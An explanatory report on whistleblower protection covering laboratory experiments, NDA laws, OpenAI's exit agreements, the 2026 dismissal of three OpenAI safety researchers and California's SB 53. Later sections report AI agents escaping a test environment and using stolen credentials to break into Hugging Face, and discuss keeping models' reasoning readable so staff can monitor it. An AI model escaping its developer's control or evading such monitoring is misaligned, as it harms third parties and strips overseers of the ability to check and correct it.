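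*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports an experiment on job protection with 648 people in Hamburg, nearly all students. In each of 30 rounds, they played in groups of four. An employer chose whether to break a rule, which earned 50 points but brought a fine of 60 if a prosecutor found out. An employee saw the choice and could file a report, true or false. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, and could pay for an investigation that always revealed the truth. The fourth player made no decisions and lost points when the employer broke the rule. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing.

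About half of the employees were less productive than the replacement an employer could hire, and without protection employers almost always dismissed them. The others were more productive than the replacement, so an employer who dismissed one lost 10 points. Employers still dismissed 30 percent of the more productive employees who reported.

The researchers then stopped employers from dismissing protected employees, and varied what an employee needed for protection.

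| | No protection | A report is enough | The report must lead to an investigation | The investigation must find misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct reported by productive employees | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Misconduct reported by less productive employees | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| False reports by productive employees | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| False reports by less productive employees | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
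| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

When a report alone was enough to protect an employee from dismissal, employees reported more misconduct. But less productive employees also filed reports in 81 percent of cases where the employer had done nothing wrong, because reporting saved their jobs. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate, and the share of misconduct they missed rose from 29 to 38 percent. Employers committed misconduct about as often as before.

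The prosecutors' caution made sense given their payoffs. They lost 10 points for investigating a guilty employer and 20 for investigating an innocent one. Ignoring a report lost them 20 points if the employer was guilty and nothing otherwise. If a share q of reports is true, the average loss is 10q + 20(1 − q) from investigating and 20q from ignoring, so investigating is the better choice only when q is above two-thirds. The share of true reports was 71 percent without protection and 58 percent with it, so a prosecutor who cared only about points should have ignored every report made under protection.

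That threshold depends on the numbers the researchers chose. If the penalty for missing a guilty employer were 40 points, investigating would be the better choice whenever more than 40 percent of reports were true. A regulator that fears a battery fire much more than a wasted inspection can therefore tolerate many more false reports.

Employees also faced no penalty for false reports in this game. In real workplaces, an employee who makes a baseless accusation may struggle to find another job, so the researchers expect fewer false reports there. They ran another version in which the replacement was no better than the less productive employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss them. Protection then roughly doubled the reporting of misconduct, and employers with less productive staff broke the rule in 32 percent of rounds instead of 50 percent. But prosecutors again investigated only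 65 percent of the reports.

### Belief or proof

Many whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, protect an employee who reasonably believes that something is wrong, even if an investigation later finds nothing. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the Hamburg paper, calls these regimes "belief-based". A "fact-based" regime protects employees only once someone has confirmed the misconduct.

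In the table, the rule under which a report is enough is belief-based, and the rule in the last column is fact-based. The last two columns differ only in whether the investigation must find misconduct, so comparing them shows the effect of requiring proof. That requirement cut false reports sharply and hardly changed the number of true ones. The 2017 version concluded that stricter requirements worked better. The 2020 version is more cautious, because prosecutors investigated 79 percent of reports in both columns. With proof required, 76 percent of reports were true, so investigating every one would have been worthwhile. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative a report is when its sender is protected.

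The experiment also tested the strict rule under easy conditions, because employees knew for certain what the employer had done and any investigation proved it at once. Real cases can take years. In *Heinisch v. Germany*, several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal of a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer, before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

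In the invented example of the battery engineer, protection cuts a bystander's expected loss from retaliation from $300,000 to $150,000. If she gets that protection only when investigators prove the concealment, and nothing else changes, she should report only if she thinks the chance of proof is above about 47 percent. An engineer with copies of the test data might be that confident, but a technician who only saw scorched packs might not be, although his report could be just as true. Protecting people who reasonably believe what they report and punishing those who deliberately lie, as Buccirossi and colleagues recommend for rewards, would keep the technician's report and still discourage the worst false ones.

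### When an inspection identifies the informant

*Crime, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019), which Mechtenberg and colleagues summarise, models the problem that arises when a regulator acts on every credible report and on nothing else. If investigations follow reports too closely, a wrongdoer who is investigated can infer that somebody talked. He can then retaliate, and an employee who foresees this says nothing.

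Suppose the managers of 100 battery plants are each hiding a fault, and only one engineer at each plant also knows about it. If 20 engineers report and the regulator inspects only their plants, each manager who is inspected knows that his engineer reported the fault. A manager can also threaten in advance to dismiss his engineer if an inspector ever comes. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out, because the regulator inspects only after a report.

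Suppose the regulator also inspects 24 of the other 80 plants at random. Of the 44 managers who meet an inspector, 20 have an informant, so each should estimate about a 45 percent chance that his engineer reported him. A manager will therefore keep a valuable engineer if he would dismiss her only when she had probably reported him. If all the managers had threatened dismissal and carried it out, more than half of the engineers they dismissed would not have reported anything.

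The extra inspections cost money. A regulator with a smaller budget could follow up 12 of the 20 reports and inspect 14 other plants, which leaves managers about equally unsure. But it would then leave eight reported hazards uninspected, which would be very hard to defend after a fire. The regulator must also commit to the policy in advance, since its staff will always be tempted to use the next inspection on the best report.

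This approach matters most when few people know the secret, because a formal promise of anonymity may then do little, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue. The main Hamburg comparison can't test the idea because employers always learned whether their employee had reported.

### Money, duty and public opinion

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested rewards on 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each firm had a manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to double a fund the firm shared, which cost six members of the public $1 each. An employee who reported the manager lost $2.50, and the manager lost $7. In some sessions the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, and so gained $2.50 instead. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about its losses and whether it could send the whistleblower a smiling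 or frowning face.

| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden from the public, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Harm visible, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three settings and had no effect in the fourth. Money may have displaced a sense of duty there, but the researchers say they can only speculate. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 26 employees on average, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone bases a policy on the exception.

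When the harm was hidden, employees were less willing to report if they expected the public to judge them. But across all the sessions where the public could judge them, 63 percent of the public sent approval and only 4 percent sent disapproval, and rewards did not make the public harsher. The game had no false reports and no retaliation by managers, so it can't show whether rewards lower the quality of reports.

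Other studies do find that financial rewards can discourage reporting. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys to compare rewards, protections, duties to report and penalties for silence, and found that offering money sometimes made people less willing to report. This risk was greatest when people already found the misconduct morally offensive, while those who felt little outrage needed a large reward. Participants were responding to hypothetical situations, so their answers had no consequences for them. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which financial incentives discouraged reporting in certain contexts.

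A simple command can also be enough to prompt a sense of duty. In a laboratory experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, a command to report increased reporting, as did rewards for reporting and fines for silence. For complaints inside a company, protection from retaliation may matter more than money. *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing* (Shipman, 2015) describes research in which strong anti-retaliation policies encouraged employees to tell internal authorities, while money did not necessarily do so, at least at first.

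These results favour offering protection first when the danger is easy to picture, such as a car catching fire, and adding money when the harm is harder to picture. They don't justify refusing to pay people who report safety hazards. In Santa Barbara the reward never significantly reduced reporting, and even engineers with a strong sense of duty have living expenses.

Insiders who took part in the wrongdoing may respond differently, because reporting also ends an arrangement they profit from. Butler and colleagues cite a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017) in which amnesty and rewards strongly deterred corrupt deals between strangers but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. A manager and an engineer who have hidden test results together for two years are more like the repeat partners than the strangers.

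### From thirty cents to a career

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In Santa Barbara, only one of four stages counted towards pay, and the computer carried out only one of the two employees' choices. Without a reward, a decision to report therefore cost about 31 cents on average if the manager broke the law, and only 8 percent of managers did. In Hamburg, dismissal cost an employee €2.67 in a round that had a one in ten chance of counting. By comparison, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimate in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000.

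The percentages therefore shouldn't go into the engineer's inequality, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low for her case. She has far more to lose than a student, but a battery fire is also far worse than taking a dollar from a stranger. The students also faced nobody who could end their careers, and they decided within minutes, without collecting documents or hiring a lawyer.

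The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, especially where it follows from a simple incentive. If filing a report will save their job, some people will file one for that reason, whether the job pays €2.67 in an experiment or a real salary. It is much less certain that a token payment offends a person's conscience in the same way as a life-changing one.

### When losing a job costs less

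Studies of real workers avoid the problem of small stakes, though they miss misconduct that stays hidden. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly, led employees to send the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

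Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. That figure is extrapolated from the effect of unemployment benefits, which replace only part of a worker's pay for a limited time. Those benefits would do little for the battery engineer, whose largest loss might be her unvested shares.

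Still, unemployment benefits have an advantage over the protection in the Hamburg game, because they don't depend on having filed a report and so give nobody a reason to invent one.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied injuries rather than complaints. American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, but many states came to forbid dismissals for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. The researchers found that injuries fell substantially where states adopted this exception, and that it explains 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Because the exception also covers injury claims, the effect can't be attributed to whistleblower protection alone. Johnson and colleagues also found that specific anti-retaliation statutes improved safety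 only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

This is the best evidence that protection can prevent harm, but it seems to conflict with the Hamburg result. One possible explanation is that employers in the game could only obey or break the rule, while a real employer who expects complaints can repair the machine.

### What workers disclosed when NDAs narrowed

Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest, covering unlawful acts in the workplace generally and applying to agreements employees had already signed, whereas New Jersey's concerned discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

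Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. The researchers compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer, before and after the laws, and set the difference against the same comparison in other states. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main results:

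- Average ratings fell by about 6 percent, mostly at firms that already had low ratings.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent.
- The section for drawbacks grew about 8 percent longer, while the section for good points stayed the same length.

Workers also hid less about themselves. The working paper *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) puts the drop at 20 percent, which suggests they feared retaliation less. Good employers' ratings suffered less than bad ones', which one might not expect if the laws had merely encouraged people with grudges.

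The laws followed the #MeToo movement, when many people were already speaking out about harassment. The 2022 paper attributes 20 to 30 percent of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs. It also finds that the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the laws, had a similar but temporary effect.

A Glassdoor review is also much easier to write than a complaint to a regulator, and nobody investigates it. The 2022 paper found signs that workers filed more complaints with OSHA and the federal agency that handles discrimination, which is more relevant to the battery engineer. An engineer in one of these states still couldn't assume that the laws cover her test results, because the laws concern unlawful conduct at work and a dangerous product may not count.

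Changing the law may not be enough if employees don't hear about it. Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, note that workers may not know their NDAs have weakened, or may still expect to need a lawyer. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate.

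Two papers from May 2026 look at how employers responded to limits on NDAs. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, finds that workplace safety improved and companies filled vacancies faster. Employers seem to have more reason to fix bad conditions when they can no longer hide them.

In the other paper, *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) followed more than 50,000 venture-backed American start-ups, many of them in technology, from 2014 to 2022. Where states weakened NDAs in harassment cases, start-ups hired about 8 percent fewer women. The fall was concentrated among junior women, who are more likely to experience harassment, and at small or male-dominated firms. De Mot and Mungan's model predicts this kind of response, in which employers avoid hiring the people most likely to have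 something to report. Chen and colleagues also found that the same start-ups promoted more women and lost more male managers.

An employer would find it harder to screen out people who might report a product hazard, because it can't run a test laboratory without engineers who understand the tests. It could still prefer applicants who seem loyal.

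## OpenAI: the exit agreements of 2024 and the dismissals of 2026

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Those who signed also had to keep the clause secret.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left that April and refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most tasks. He said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. That May, Transformer counted him among eight safety-minded employees who had recently left.

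Because he refused, he was free to criticise OpenAI, but he still owed it confidentiality and couldn't publish, for example, an internal test result to support his criticism.

Foot Locker offered departing employees extra money as severance, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. Suppose the battery engineer has resigned, so she no longer fears dismissal, and she values stopping the fires at $150,000. If she would certainly lose $400,000 in shares by refusing to sign, she signs. In her original calculation, the same $400,000 counted for only $80,000, because the company might never have sued her.

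The clause also bound people who had nothing to report. Almost everyone had a reason to sign the agreement, and nobody who signed could mention it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was content or had been silenced.

Press reports exposed the terms in mid-May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and that the company had never carried it out. Within about a week of the reports, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard exit papers, told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise. D. E. Shaw, by contrast, took six years and an SEC investigation to finish correcting its contracts.

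No court or agency appears to have decided whether the agreements broke the law. A company can generally pay a former employee not to criticise it in public, except on a few subjects such as sexual harassment. Federal labour law sets some limits. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against severance terms that broadly silence ordinary staff, but the ruling does not cover supervisors.

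OpenAI's contracts were harder to defend where they affected contact with the government. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements made no exception for reports to the agency. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive whistleblower awards. If the complaint described the wording accurately, the terms resemble those for which the SEC penalised KBR, D. E. Shaw and Foot Locker under Rule 21F-17, which also covers private companies. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case.

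### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

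- Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- To create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed and the company can't take back a published secret. But without something like it, an employee whose managers ignore a lawful but dangerous practice has nowhere else to report it.

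OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline helps only if employees trust the people who answer it, and OpenAI's recent record gave them some reason not to. The board had removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the later investigation gave staff no confidential way to share what they knew. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office asked whether OpenAI itself followed the strict non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers.

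Developers' policies are hard to compare because few companies have published them in full. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained such clauses, and the company had released signatories from them. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation but isn't written for AI risks. In each case, the employer makes the promises and also investigates complaints that it has broken them. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, an outside official can order a company to reinstate an employee.

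### Under oath in Oakland

More evidence about OpenAI came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now has a competing AI business. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The judge warned lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to KSAT's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Safety came up anyway, mostly as evidence about OpenAI's mission and Altman's honesty.

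Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony about safety practice. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". The press had already reported the outline of this story.

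Tasha McCauley, a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the board doubted it could trust what he said. Piedmont Exedra reports that she described resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she also said Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for AGI, said OpenAI became more focused on products while she was there. She left after the company told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team.

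Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reports that several other witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. One, the company's "chief futurist", recalled Musk calling him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's own commitment to safety.

| Subject | What people had already disclosed | What the testimony added |
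|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews | Former staff wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 went into use in India too early, in breach of OpenAI's procedures | Murati swore that Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review |
| Honesty with the board | Transformer relayed reports in 2024 that Altman had misled a director about McCauley's views on a colleague | McCauley gave her account under oath |
| Safety teams | In May 2024 OpenAI said it was closing a team that worked on controlling advanced AI | Campbell explained why the closure of her own team made her leave |

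The testimony mostly confirmed what was already known, which is still useful because a named witness who risks prosecution for lying is harder to dismiss than an anonymous source. But the central events dated from 2023, so the testimony came too late to help a regulator stop a release. Musk's lawyers also had little reason to ask about hazards that didn't help their case. They might never have called an employee who knew of a dangerous model but nothing about OpenAI's charitable status.

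The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whose account was right. Bloomberg Law describes the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

### A leak inquiry and three dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

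Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's technical contact for METR. His colleague Mikita Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and both men were campaigning to keep this reasoning readable so that staff can check it for misbehaviour. A third researcher, Jasmine Wang, co-led work on the company's safety cases and had called publicly for slower AI development.

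On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR had contracted him to help analyse the Hugging Face records. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

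OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement of October 9, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full, also refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

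The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each tells a different story about the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
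- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for companies to keep models' reasoning visible. He says that he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI says that it had no problem with the access itself.

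In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being The Information's source. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking.

Both sides accept that some of the researchers used Signal to talk to an outsider. They disagree about whether OpenAI had allowed those conversations and whether the researchers shared secrets in them. The deleted messages might have settled the second question. Without them, OpenAI may struggle to prove that the researchers shared secrets, and the researchers can't prove that they didn't.

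Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. All three researchers had openly criticised the company or the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Korbak saying publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he was allowed to say so. The company also had good reason to worry about its secrets. On October 13 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer it accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

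OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and they say it gave them no written explanation. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold an explanation from the three themselves, and Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly.

An earlier case also makes outsiders suspicious of the 2026 dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, that he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. The similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI retaliated in 2026, since any company with valuable secrets will sometimes fire people for leaking them.

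### An evaluator is not a regulator

Rule 21F-17, Dodd-Frank and the federal trade-secret immunity don't protect an employee who talks only to a private evaluator, even in confidence. Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to listed companies, and according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, OpenAI has ruled out going public this year. California's law on frontier developers protects certain reports to authorities and within the company, but not to outside evaluators.

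The researchers might therefore have a stronger claim based on what they told their managers than on what they told METR. If Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI concerned a danger that the law covers, he could argue that the company used its information rules as a pretext for firing him. He would still need evidence of why OpenAI fired him, and OpenAI holds most of it.

An employee who talks to an evaluator is protected mainly by the employer's permission. OpenAI had given METR access and made Korbak the contact, which supports his claim that talking to METR was his job. But permission to help with one investigation doesn't cover every subject or messaging app, and the company can decide afterwards what it did cover. The three researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

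Companies can set clearer rules. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic researcher who follows that rule can cite it if the disclosure is later questioned. The airlines' reporting programmes go further, because the employer doesn't decide alone whether a report qualifies for protection. METR has no such say in dismissals, and it declined to comment on those at OpenAI.

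### Since the dismissals

The three researchers published their letter on October 8. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a cautious employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke might well avoid outsiders.

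Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI fired the researchers two days after signing a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors support whistleblowers professionally. Their argument that voluntary oversight lets a company choose what to share holds even if OpenAI was right about all three employees.

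On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

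In their letter, the lawmakers also cite a New York Times report that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees did what they are expected to do under a company's internal policy, and it didn't prevent the breach. The lawmakers add that OpenAI left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

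On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off, and so far it hasn't. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements as short pilots in which assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to some staff. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Balesni said that the terms under negotiation in his last week sounded "not even close" to the access Altman had promised.

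Under one of the terms, Apollo Research, another of the assessors, can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a hidden fault and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo has to find other proof. Otherwise it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

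California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Bonta had opened his investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, so he was already investigating the company when it fired the three. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

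An investigator with so few documents needs witnesses. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the attack at the centre of the lawsuit, and their confidentiality agreements generally wouldn't excuse them from complying with a valid subpoena. As of early December, none of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI or filed a public complaint against it.

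## Laws and bills that protect staff at AI developers

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous practice at an AI developer may be legal. Suppose a tester finds a weakness in the closed environment where her company tests AI agents, and thinks an agent could use it to reach the internet. Her managers plan to fix it after the next release. No statute regulates how to build a test environment, so they have broken none. If she warns a regulator and the company fires her, most whistleblower laws may not protect her.

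OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in July 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers whether current law would have protected a hypothetical employee who had spotted the risk and warned the government beforehand, and concludes that this is unclear. Much depends on where the person works and whether they are an employee or a contractor.

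### SB 53 and its two groups of employees

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, could identify only two frontier developers from public information that month, OpenAI and xAI. It classed only OpenAI as large.

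Every employee of these companies gets some protection. California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager, and SB 53 gave developers new legal duties. For example, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken one of these rules is protected when reporting it.

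A smaller group, which SB 53 calls "covered employees", can also report dangers that break no law. FindLaw's text of the statute defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team. The tester has a good claim to be covered, but a salesperson who overheard her describing the weakness probably does not.

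A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, such a risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

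To use invented figures, a small but material chance of a $2 billion incident could meet the definition, but a near-certain loss of $900 million would not. Ten separate incidents costing $200 million each would not meet it either. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however much damage it does.

The tester's warning fits the third category because she fears that an agent will escape, but she can't know in advance how much harm it would do. An agent that breaks into another company's servers might cause a few million dollars of damage or might shut down a hospital network. If she can reasonably predict only a break-in at one company, SB 53 doesn't protect her warning.

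Her lawyer should therefore read the company's safety framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the framework promises a sealed test environment and the company knows it isn't sealed, the company may be breaking SB 53 after all. Any employee could then report the violation without having to predict 50 casualties. This doesn't work if the framework is vague, or if the developer is too small to need one.

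### Where a Californian can send the warning

SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI says that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but the law doesn't protect a covered employee who warns it about a danger that breaks no law. Nor does it protect a covered employee who tells the press, even when the danger is imminent.

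A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in a report. This is close to the anonymous route to the board that the "right to warn" letter requested in 2024.

An employee may use SB 53's internal channel in good faith, but the protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. An employee with an honest but poorly founded suspicion may therefore have no claim under the law if managers identify them. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid managers to try to identify the sender, which may be easy in a small team.

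LawAI also criticises the external channels for having no confidentiality rules. This overstates the problem with the attorney general's hotline, which covered employees may use. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, existing law requires the state to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, and SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from public records requests.

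A more serious problem is that the weakness might stay open even if the tester keeps her job. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. In the inequality from the first section, the chance that the weakness stays open lowers V, the value she puts on stopping the harm.

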